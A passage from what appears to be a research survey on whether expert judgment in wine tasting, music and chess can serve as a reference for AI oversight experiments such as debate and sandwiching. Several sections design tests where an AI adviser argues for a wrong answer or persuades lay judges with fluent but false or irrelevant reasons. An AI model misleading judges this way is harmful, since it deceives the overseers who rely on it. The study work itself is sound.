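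The experts could tell the dyed Chardonnay from a real red, but they described it more accurately when black glasses hid its colour. A faint smell from the dye cannot explain this, because it would have been present in the black glasses too. Among 23 social drinkers who did the same test, seeing the colour made no clear difference. They found the task very hard and rated some samples almost indiscriminately, so the test could have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits the idea that colour misleads experts because they have smelled hundreds of red wines and firmly expect a red one to smell a certain way.

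*How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red wine?* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) also replaced the forced choice with ratings and found the effect again. In black glasses, people detected some red-wine odours in the white wine even without the dye, though more weakly than in a real red. Twistel and colleagues therefore suggest that colour directs attention to odours actually present in the wine.

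If they are right, an advocate in a debate who tells a judge to smell the raspberry may affect the judge in the way the dye did, and the judge may then find some raspberry in whichever glass the advocate names. Irving and Askell wanted judges who could recognise a true claim once somebody presented it, but wine judges might also think they recognise a misleading claim as true.

### Skills with a right answer

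Asking what a wine is differs from all of this because the answer can be checked. The label gives the grape, region and year, and a laboratory can measure acidity or test for the compound that causes most cork taint. A taster's answer is right or wrong regardless of how many colleagues agree with it, so trainees can be scored against the facts. The Master Sommelier candidates described earlier take a test of this kind.

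People have some ability to tell red wine from white even with little to go on. Morrot's team estimated from their own experiments that people can do it by smell alone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asterisk describes a study by Pineau and colleagues in which students ranked wines by how strongly they tasted of berries, without knowing which were red and which were white. The students did much better than chance when nobody was trying to fool them.

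Expert training seems to improve recognition more than description. In earlier experiments, Parr and colleagues found that wine experts were better than novices at recognising wine-related odours they had smelled before, but no better at naming them. This looks like tacit knowledge. Experts also vary a great deal in the words they use. When the 29 New Zealand experts each gave two words for the Pinot Noir, they produced about 40 different descriptions, from black cherry to "good sausages". The most common was plum, which seven people chose. The four sets of professional tasting notes that Morrot's team analysed each used different vocabulary for red wines and for white, but had nothing else in common.

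### Wine tasks for a sandwiching test

A language model cannot taste wine, but it has been trained on more tasting notes, vintage reports and price lists than any sommelier could read. It could plausibly beat most experts at guessing a wine's origin from a written description, or at predicting a critic's score from the label. Predicting scores might mostly require knowing reputations, which a layperson could also look up. Given laboratory measurements of a wine, a model might also identify its grape or region better than a human taster. Experimenters would need to confirm this advantage before using it in a test.

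Asking judges which wine they prefer would be the weakest choice of task. A single critic's ratings are a noisy reference, competition medals may be a nearly worthless one, and a lay judge who prefers the cheaper wine may just have different tastes.

The question of which wine is in a glass has a definite answer, but a lay judge may be able to check little of what advocates say about it. Suppose two advocates argue over which of two glasses holds the Riesling. The judge can taste both but doesn't know what a Riesling tastes like, and Weil's third experiment suggests that a critic's description won't help. Simpler claims might help. If an advocate says that Riesling is usually the more acidic of the two grapes and that the left glass tastes sharper, the judge can look up the first claim and taste the wines to check the second. The experimenters can then use a laboratory test to find out whether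 the judge tasted correctly.

Detecting faults looks like a more promising test. Experimenters could add a measured amount of a known fault to one of two glasses, so they would know the right answer without relying on experts. They could adjust the dose until untrained tasters working alone did little better than chance but improved once someone had shown them what to smell for. A model given the laboratory readings could identify the faulty glass, and it could either advise the taster honestly or argue for the wrong glass. Some pairs should contain no fault, to measure how often an adviser can convince a taster that they smell one.

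## Music performance and composition

A recording is a more convenient test item than a glass of wine because any number of judges can replay the same performance. But most of the evidence on expert judgment in music comes from live examinations and competitions, where judges usually hear a performance once and can see who is playing.

### Examiners and juries

Thompson and Williamon (2003), in *Evaluating evaluation*, had three experienced evaluators mark performances by students at the Royal College of Music in London, using a scheme adapted from a British examination board. The evaluators' marks correlated only moderately, and there was some evidence that the instrument each evaluator played had biased their marking.

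The scheme had separate items for different aspects of playing, but the marks rose and fell together. Students who were good at one aspect may have been good at the others, or the evaluators may have formed one overall impression and filled in the form to match. In the second case, experimenters would learn little more from a detailed rubric than from a single mark, and an advocate who cited a high mark for phrasing would not be giving a lay judge any separate evidence.

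Competitions use larger juries, and some now publish how each juror voted. The Chopin Competition (2025) in Warsaw released both the original scores and the corrected ones that decided the result. The correction brings each score to within three points of the jury's average in the first stage and within two points in later stages. The original scores are better for measuring agreement, because the correction makes jurors appear to agree more than they did.

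International Arts Manager's *sideNotes* complains that this system favours consensus and puts pianists who take artistic risks at a disadvantage. The effect depends on how the jury splits. Suppose that 14 of the 17 jurors give a pianist 18 points and the other three give 25. Under the two-point rule, the average falls from 19.2 to 18.6. If the other three give 11 points instead, the average rises from 16.8 to 17.4. A risky performance could produce either split, so the rule could help or hurt a pianist who takes risks.

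### The luck of the draw

The piano finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium were once close to an experiment on the jury. In each final from 1952 to 1991, twelve pianists played, two each evening, in an order the organisers had drawn at random before the competition began. If the jury had responded only to the playing, a pianist's slot would not have affected the ranking.

Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that finalists who performed first were less likely to finish near the top, and that those who performed on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was stronger for piano than for violin. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, confirmed the pattern with contests from 1956 to 1999 and found that playing later on a given day also helped.

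Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, suggests that jurors may be severe until they get used to the concerto. It is written for the competition, so the jury doesn't know it, and each finalist has one week to learn it. This would explain why finalists do badly on the first evening. It explains less well why the second pianist of each evening has an advantage, since the jury has heard the concerto six times by the start of the fourth evening.

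Whatever causes this mistake, jurors share it because they all hear the finalists in the same order, so a larger jury would not remove it. Experimenters who use recordings can avoid the problem by playing them in a different order for each expert.

The draw also helps to show whether a high rank itself advances a pianist's career or only reflects ability. Pianists who place well go on to greater success, but that might be because they are better pianists. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002) point out in *Expert opinion and compensation* that the playing order affects a pianist's rank but is unrelated to ability. If rank itself didn't matter, pianists who drew a bad slot would later do just as well as equally good pianists who drew a better one.

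Ginsburgh reports results for 132 finalists, whom twelve critics later rated, with a maximum total of 48 points. In a simple comparison, finalists received about 1.5 more points for each place higher they ranked. The figure was about 2.4 when the analysis used only the part of the ranking that playing order and sex predicted, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two figures may not differ. Including sex is questionable because women's careers may suffer for reasons unrelated to their rank, a problem that playing order doesn't have.

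The jury's verdict helped to produce a pianist's later reputation, so the reputation is not an independent check on the jury. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace expert panels with the test of time. Ginsburgh also concludes that the finalists' ranking probably doesn't reflect their talent. The order effect alone doesn't show that, because luck might move a pianist a few places in a ranking that otherwise reflects talent.

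### The audience's choice

In many competitions the audience also awards a prize, voting while the jury deliberates, so in principle neither knows the other's choice. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) covers 370 such contests held between 1979 and 2021. The jury and the audience picked the same winner 38% of the time. A typical contest had five or six finalists, so they would match by chance about 18% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.24.

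The disagreements were often mild. The jury ranked two-thirds of the audience's winners first or second, but did not rank about one in seven at all. The match rate varied by discipline, from 27% for piano to 75% for conducting.

Asmat and colleagues describe these audiences as mostly well-informed enthusiasts, along with agents and concert organisers, so they are not really lay judges. It is also unclear whether the jury was right when it disagreed with the audience. Women were about four percentage points less likely than men to win first prize, and musicians from the host country were about eight points less likely than foreigners, against an average chance of 18%. Neither group did detectably worse with the audience. Asmat and colleagues do not call this proof of unfairness, since nobody has an objective measure of how well the finalists played.

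They also checked who went on to win other competitions. Winning an audience prize sometimes predicted later wins, while winning first prize did not. This may reflect musicians' careers more than the quality of the judgment, since a musician who has won a major first prize might enter only the hardest contests or stop competing.

Pop music provides some evidence in the experts' favour. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2003), in *Expert judgment versus public opinion*, compared national finals of the Eurovision Song Contest and found that results depended less on factors unrelated to quality when experts judged than when the public did. According to Asmat and colleagues, one of these factors was the order of performance, which affected both groups, but the public more than the experts. The comparison is imperfect because the experts attended in person while the public watched on television, and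 the two groups judged different contests.

### Winners picked with the sound off

In 2013 the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay reported that people identify competition winners better from silent video than from sound. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) describes her experiments in detail. Participants saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists from each of ten competitions, mostly for piano, and tried to pick the winner, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

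In one of Tsay's experiments, 106 people with little or no experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video but only 25.5% of the time from sound alone. A group of 35 professional musicians did no better, scoring 46.6% with silent video and 20.5% with sound. Most people did not expect this. When Tsay offered participants a bonus for correct answers and let them choose their clips, 58.5% chose sound alone.

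The low scores for sound are odd because people who heard no difference between the finalists would score about 33%. Musicians who score 20.5% must be hearing something that makes them prefer the wrong player. A likely explanation is that the eventual winner often happened to sound worse in these six-second clips. With only ten sets of clips, a few unlucky choices could produce such scores, and testing more people on the same clips would only repeat the result more precisely.

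Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, tested this by changing the clips. They first repeated Tsay's experiment with nine of her ten sets and 375 people and found the same pattern, although silent video beat chance by only 5 percentage points instead of 13. When they used different six-second clips from comparable performances and showed only the winner and the runner-up, the advantage of silent video disappeared. In a third experiment, they paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, and people did well with sound but no better than chance without it.

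Mehr and colleagues changed both the clips and the number of players in their second experiment, so they can't say which change affected the results. They point out that choosing among three players has a weakness, because someone who can always rule out the worst player and guesses between the other two will score 50%, about what Tsay's participants scored. The original videos also differed in camera movement, in how revealing the players' clothes were, and in whether their hands were visible.

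Vogt and colleagues removed some of these differences. They used clips of 16 to 25 seconds from four violin competitions in which the winner and two other semi-finalists had played the same passage and been filmed in a similar way. Their 104 participants still got the best results with silent video.

| Experiment | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, 185 novices | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
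| Tsay, 103 professional musicians | 33.3% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips of winner and runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and early-round loser | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues, matched violin clips | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

Vogt and colleagues conclude that the effect is real. Their experiment makes camera work a less likely explanation, but it used only four sets of clips, so the result may still depend on which clips were chosen. The clips also came from the semi-finals, while the jury chose its winner after hearing a further round.

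Other attempts have given mixed results. In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, 96 novices watched silent clips from a later study of Tsay's on ensembles and scored 35%, no better than guessing. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025) used clips of Japanese brass bands. Their 301 participants scored 40.9% with silent video, which was better than chance but not clearly different from the other conditions. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, compared piano with the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument. They expected sight to be the better guide when two players were close in quality, and sound when they were far apart. The piano results supported only the first prediction, and the shamisen results only the second.

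Listeners can probably hear large differences in quality but mostly can't hear small ones in a few seconds, though silent video sometimes helps with the small ones. It may help because players who move more expressively also play better. But the juries watched the players too, and if a jury rewards confident movement, people who see only the movement will agree with the jury more often, whether or not the winner played best. Every experiment in the table uses the jury's decision as its reference verdict, so none of them can separate these explanations.

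An experimenter who tested an oversight aid against competition results would have the same difficulty. An adviser could help lay judges match those results more often by telling them to ignore the sound and watch the player's shoulders. This would count as a success in the experiment, although the judges would have learned nothing about how to listen.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the experts who would give the reference verdict. Tsay's professionals heard six seconds of each player, whereas a jury hears whole works over several rounds. Vogt and colleagues found that professional violinists and violists did better with sound alone than people who had never played either instrument, but the study included only six of these professionals.

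### Old violins and new ones

Leading violinists still favour the instruments that Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri made in Cremona about three centuries ago. Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested this preference in 2014 by having ten soloists try six old Italian violins and six new ones without knowing which was which. Six soloists chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour, and the group could not tell old from new better than chance.

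The soloists did hear differences, since one new violin was a clear favourite, but the differences they cared about did not match the labels "old" and "new". A player can be an excellent judge of violins and still fail to tell a violin's age. Age is tempting as a test question because, like a wine's grape, it has a definite answer.

*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that blind tests have favoured Stradivari's instruments when listeners could switch freely between recordings, but not when they heard live performances. It argues that the live tests are unreliable because listeners forget how the previous violin sounded and nobody matches the instruments for loudness. Both objections are reasonable for an audience in a hall, but they have less force for a soloist who can pick up the other violin and play the same phrase again.

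Players also seem to agree more about bad violins than about good ones. In *Investigating the Role of Auditory and Tactile Modalities in Violin Quality Evaluation*, 20 violinists ranked five violins. When they played normally, 12 put the same violin last, while their first choices were spread mainly over three others. Two randomly selected players would agree on the worst violin 38% of the time and on the best 24% of the time, compared with 20% if everyone chose by chance. The players seem to have disliked the unpopular violin's sound, because only two put it last when they could not hear what they were playing.

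The wine judges in California were likewise more consistent about wines they disliked. If this pattern is general, experimenters may get a more reliable reference verdict by asking experts to pick the worst of several items instead of the best. That would also suit a critique, which is meant to find flaws.

### Generated songs

AI-generated music often has no player to watch, so listeners have no visual cues. Systems such as Suno can turn a one-sentence description into a complete song with vocals, which lets experimenters cheaply produce songs that no participant has heard before.

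Professional ratings can supply a reference verdict. *SongEval*, a 2025 dataset by Yao and colleagues, contains 2,399 full-length songs scored by 16 annotators with musical backgrounds. The annotators rated each song's coherence, memorability, clarity of structure and overall musicality, and how natural the singer's breathing and phrasing sounded. Models trained on these scores predicted them better than earlier automatic measures did.

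A model of this kind learns what these annotators tend to like, including any tastes they share. It could predict their scores almost perfectly and still be wrong wherever the annotators are wrong. The five scores may also rise and fall together, as the marks at the Royal College of Music did, in which case the model has learned one overall score. It would also be of little use for advising listeners, who have no way to check a score of 3.8 for musicality.

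People often ask whether listeners can tell that a machine made a song. Like asking soloists whether a violin is old, this tests whether they can identify origin, not whether they can judge quality. A listener might recognise generated vocals from a slight metallic edge without knowing whether the song is any good, or judge songs well without being able to guess their origin. For an oversight experiment, experimenters need to know how far ordinary listeners differ from musicians in judging quality. They should measure this on the songs they plan to use, because song generators change quickly and a gap that existed with last year's songs may have closed.

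### What an adviser could point to

Some claims about music are true or false regardless of taste. Software can compare a recording with the score and list the wrong notes, or measure how far a singer's pitch is from the intended note. Textbooks of traditional harmony forbid parallel fifths, in which two voices a fifth apart (C and G, for example) move together to another fifth (D and A). A program can find every instance of these in a score.

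A lay listener could confirm many of these claims with help. If an adviser says that a pianist played a wrong note, the adviser can play the bar as written and then as performed, and most people would probably hear the difference. A flat note is easy to hear beside the same note in tune. Parallel fifths are harder to hear when four voices sing at once, but the listener could hear the two voices alone or count the steps between their notes on the page. These checks work much like checking a single pixel in Irving and Askell's photograph game, where one small check settles a larger argument.

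Such checks don't settle which performance or piece is better. A violinist may play a note slightly sharp on purpose, and Debussy used parallel fifths because he wanted their sound. A performance with two wrong notes can be better than a clean but dull one.

Claims about interpretation are usually part fact and part taste. An advocate might say that a pianist slows down before the climax, and that this makes the climax more powerful. The listener can hear the slowing once somebody mentions it, and software can measure it. The opposing advocate may accept that the pianist slows down but call it mannered. The two sides have then identified exactly what they disagree about, but the listener can only judge it by ear, and their ear may not be good enough.

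In a debate, a song's originality is easier to attack than to defend. An advocate who says the song copies an older one can play both for the listener to compare, but the listener has to trust the opposing advocate's knowledge of music to accept that no similar song exists. Debate could therefore expose borrowed melodies fairly well, but it might be unfair to an original piece if the critic can always find something that sounds a little like it.

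### An experiment with aided listeners

No published experiment seems to have asked lay listeners to judge music with and without an AI adviser and then had musicians score their judgments. The studies of competitions suggest how to design such an experiment.

The test should use dozens of pairs of recordings, with the same passage played at the same loudness in each pair. Ten sets of clips were too few to settle the question about sight and sound. The pairs should also be neither too easy nor too hard. In Mehr's third experiment, unaided listeners who heard a winner and an early-round loser were right 68% of the time, so an aid could still improve their accuracy. Pairs of finalists are riskier, because a few seconds of each may not contain enough information for anyone to tell them apart.

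The reference verdict should come from musicians who hear only the recordings. Each musician should hear them in a different random order, with some pairs repeated to measure self-consistency. Competition results are a poor substitute because the jury saw the players and heard much music that is not in the clips.

Some pairs should be two copies of one performance, with a wrong note or a flat phrase edited into one of them. Because the experimenters know which copy has the error, they can see whether an adviser helps listeners hear it or persuades them that they heard an imaginary one. The model must also be able to do the task. If it can't hear the music reliably, the experimenters could give it the score and measurements of pitch and timing.

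Another group could judge the same performances on video, and the advocates could mention how the players move. If this group agreed more often with the original jury but less often with musicians who had only heard the recordings, the advocates would have taught them to judge performances by how the players look instead of how they sound.

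## Chess annotation

Chess players have explained moves to one another in annotated games for centuries. An annotation marks a move as good or bad, usually with an exclamation mark or a question mark, and gives a reason. In "23.Rd1? The rook belongs on e1, where it keeps the knight out of e4", the question mark labels White's 23rd move as bad and the sentence after it explains why. Computers can now tell good moves from bad ones better than any human. The reason is still a matter of judgment, because two strong players can agree that a move was bad but disagree about why.

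### The engine's verdict

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and picks the move whose continuation scores best. It outputs an evaluation and a principal variation (Barthelemy, 2025, *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*). The evaluation is a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and is positive when White is better. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides that goes with that score.

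A bad move leaves the player much worse off than the engine's choice would have. The free chess site Lichess converts centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, because a pawn matters more in a close game. By its formula, a player who goes from level to a pawn down loses about 9 percentage points, while one whose lead shrinks from ten pawns to nine loses about 1. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use this formula to label moves in *Hallucinations on the Board*, calling a loss of more than 20 points a mistake and more than 30 a blunder. They don't score moves that lose between 10 and 20 points, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about these moves, sometimes for sound practical reasons.

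Apart from these close calls, an engine gives a far better reference verdict than any panel of wine critics or musicians. It can label thousands of positions overnight, and no human plays well enough to overrule it.

The evaluation assumes that both players will find the best moves, but most people won't. In Barthelemy's model, a player's chance of finding the best move depends on how much better it is than the second-best one. He assumes that experts can detect differences of about 10 centipawns and beginners only about 100. If the best move is 50 centipawns better at each of eight successive turns, counting both sides, an expert would find the whole sequence about 95% of the time and a beginner about 2%. Positions in top-level games are also mostly close. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of positions were within a pawn of equal. A beginner may be unable to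 use a correct evaluation of +80, which is why people want the reason as well.

### Programs that write the comments

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier attempts to generate explanations of chess moves. In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues collected moves and comments from an online forum and trained a network to write a comment for a given move. Zang and colleagues added chess-playing models in 2019, and Lee and colleagues combined a language model with a chess engine in 2022. These teams relied on automatic measures, such as how closely the wording matched a human's comment on the same move. Matching wording is a poor test because two good comments on the same move may discuss different things, such as attack and defence.

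Kim's own system gives a language model some of the concepts that an engine's network seems to track, such as king safety. For each concept, the team used an older engine to find positions where the concept was very strong or very weak. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the internal activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural engine. Comparing a concept's score before and after a move shows how much the move changed it. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the concepts that changed most, along with the engine's evaluation.

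Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776, which is strong for an amateur, each rated 250 comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o working alone scored 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness, while the forum users' comments scored 0.62 for both. With the engine and the concepts, GPT-4o reached 0.91 for fluency and 0.60 for correctness.

The five players agreed fairly well about correctness, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.54, but much less about relevance and completeness, at 0.24 each. The scales may explain part of this gap, because correctness had three levels while the others had five, and this kind of kappa counts ratings of four and five as full disagreement. Still, it seems easier to agree on whether a comment is true than on whether it identifies what matters.

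### Testing a reason on nearby boards

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) found a way to test part of a reason against the engine instead of against opinion. They express the reason as a motif, a property a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". Each motif is a short program, so a computer can check it on any board. If a motif explains why one move is better than another, it should be true of positions that follow the better move and false of those that follow the worse one.

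A motif can distinguish two moves without helping much to explain the evaluation. In one example, the engine's first choice was to capture with a pawn and its second was to capture with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the pawn capture and false after the queen capture, but that difference did little to explain why either side stood better.

Press and Golubev use nearby negatives to catch motifs like this. They follow the good continuation for several moves, then have the player with the advantage choose a weaker move that loses it. The resulting board looks much like the good ones, and Black still has a pawn on d6. If a motif is still true of this board, it doesn't describe what gave the player the advantage.

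The test uses 100 positions from master games. For each position, a language model is given four boards that follow the better move and four that follow the worse one, and it proposes up to three motifs. The researchers check each motif on 24 new boards: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. The generalization score is the motif's lowest accuracy across these three groups. A motif with perfect accuracy on the positives and negatives but zero accuracy on the nearby negatives would score zero, whereas an average would give it 67%.

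Language models did badly when simply asked for motifs. One motif from Anthropic's Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. It matched the boards the model had seen, but it also matched every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model build a stock of general motifs before it explains anything. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif and the program tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. One motif, being ahead in material, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it selects motifs that are useful in general and fit the example boards.

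| Model | Score when asked directly | Score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Every model improved, though DeepSeek's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Kim's concept-guided method scored 5.1% with Fable 5, but Press and Golubev had to convert its comments into code first, so the comparison may be unfair to a system that writes for people. BinProp also helped all eight models in Go and seven in draughts, where Fable 5 did better without it.

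The scores are low in absolute terms. A motif whose value on each board was set by a coin flip would score about 35% on average, which is higher than any model in the table. Real motifs can do worse than a coin flip because they tend to have the same value on boards that look alike, and the nearby negatives were built to look like the positives. The score is therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for measuring how much of the engine's advantage a motif explains. It does seem to be informative, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed with the engine more often when Press and Golubev used them to choose between continuations.

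### What masters prefer

Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters (two ranks below grandmaster), to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, and one of the explanations came from BinProp. The players chose the explanation that better showed why a position was good for White or Black, making 232 choices in all.

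Two masters agreed on 63% of the questions they both answered (a kappa of 0.26), the same rate as in the earlier examples on noise and close to that of the Australian wine critics. The pairs of explanations may have been hard to judge because both came from the same model. But the masters could all have settled which move was better by consulting an engine, so they disagreed only about the reason.

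| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% | 48.5% to 70.9% |
| At least 75% of masters agreed | 133 | 66.9% | 49.6% to 82.8% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% | 48.4% to 94.7% |

The preference for BinProp grows as the masters agree more, but all three intervals include 50%. The growth is also weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only unanimous questions exaggerates any preference. Suppose five masters judged every question, and each independently had a 60% chance of preferring BinProp on each one. BinProp would then win 88% of the unanimous questions, even though those questions were no clearer than the others.

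The masters slightly preferred whichever explanation had the higher generalization score, choosing it 60.8% of the time overall and 77.5% of the time when they were unanimous. The interval for the unanimous choices, 52.9% to 95.2%, excludes 50%, so there is some evidence that the automatic score agrees with the masters' judgment. A larger study could settle this without much work, since each choice takes a master only a short time.

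### A strong player that explains itself

The systems described so far explain moves that someone else chose. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a model that chooses a move and explains it. It has about 4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest language models. It combines a version of Leela, which supplies information about the position, with a small general-purpose language model that writes the text.

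The team first taught the language model to answer simple questions, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, from Leela's internal activations. They then trained it on explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model then improved on its own work over seven rounds. In each round, it suggested three moves in a position and explained the position that followed each one. Another language model merged these into one explanation of why the best move was better than the other two. The team used an engine to filter out bad moves, then trained the model on the merged explanations.

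QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. Each estimate rests on 32 games, so it could easily be wrong by 100 points, but not by enough to close the gaps between QUEEN and the other two models.

The quality of the writing is much less certain, because no masters graded it. GPT-5.6 Sol graded it instead, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave both QUEEN's explanations and its own 3.51 for considering the right alternatives. For using chess ideas correctly and without inventing any, it gave QUEEN 2.76 and itself 3.61. A grader that is also a competitor may favour its own style, so the true gap could be smaller. Bhaskar and colleagues still accept that there is a weakness, and suggest that when the model invents a tactical idea in one round, merging can carry it into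 the next. The engine filter removes bad moves but does not check the ideas in the text.

QUEEN therefore plays almost as well as a grandmaster, but the reasons it gives may be worse than those of a much weaker player, so its results do not show that its comments are sound.

It is also unclear whether the text reflects how QUEEN chose the move. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and then invent a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so it doesn't just copy. But it could still make up reasons for the moves it chooses itself, and human concepts may not be enough to express the real reasons. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers represented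 ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

A chess engine might be able to use examples to teach people concepts they have no words for. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network still came to represent many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that humans didn't have.

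The researchers defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction along which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step. This produced many candidates. To test whether each could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version played better in new positions. This test removed about 98% of the candidates. They then removed 27% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts better than human games did.

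Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
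| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which tempted Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

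All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The sample is very small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. The study also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

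Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves. A puzzle counted as solved when the answer matched AlphaZero's, so their scores would have risen just as much if AlphaZero's moves had been bad. This matters little in chess, because AlphaZero's results against other players show how strong it is. In a field without such results, experts who studied a system's answers might come to agree with it more often without getting better at noticing its mistakes. To test for that, experimenters could mix in some puzzles with a plausible but inferior solution and see whether the trained grandmasters rejected it.

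### A fluent reason for a bad move

A reader with a chess engine can catch a bad move in seconds, however well somebody defends it. An oversight experiment would take the engine away, leaving the reader with only the board and the explanation.

Some false explanations are still easy to catch. Hebbar and colleagues give the example of a comment claiming that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The queen reaches the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Anyone who knows how the queen moves could check all three claims, much as a listener could check for a wrong note.

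Judging the move itself is harder. Hebbar and colleagues asked language models to explain moves to an intermediate player without telling them whether the moves were good. A model without an engine is in much the same position as the weaker reader. Of the 265 moves, 41 were bad. Without an engine, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but its scores imply that it was right about only five of them. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about six. With an engine and other chess tools, it caught all 41. Newer models may do better without tools.

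A fluent comment can also get a high rating from a judge that doesn't check it. Hebbar and colleagues collected 264 generated comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. A language-model grader designed by Kim's team still rated about 40% of them highly relevant. The grader had some engine analysis, but its task was to rate relevance, not truth, so its ratings don't show that it judged the claims to be true.

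Human readers seem to be more alert. The five players in Kim's study gave GPT-4o's comments high marks for fluency and low marks for correctness, so good prose did not simply fool them. Many of the errors were crude, however. The players also recorded what was wrong:

| Type of error | GPT-4o alone | With an engine | With an engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or non-existent piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
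| Misjudged immediate tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misjudged long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Misjudged the move or position overall | 32% | 30% | 34% |

Better tools removed many of the errors that a beginner could catch but almost none of the errors of overall judgment. Hebbar and colleagues found something similar in newer models, where tools nearly eliminated illegal moves and misplaced pieces, leaving mostly tactical misjudgments. As models improve, a weaker reader who relies on spotting obvious blunders in the text will therefore find fewer of them, even if the advice is still sometimes wrong.

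An explanation can also mislead without containing any false statement. A reader can check the board to confirm that "Black has a pawn on d6", but Press and Golubev needed an engine and a set of nearby negatives to show that this explained nothing. Titled players chose the explanation from direct prompting over BinProp's about 40% of the time, so a club player probably can't reliably tell whether a true reason is relevant.

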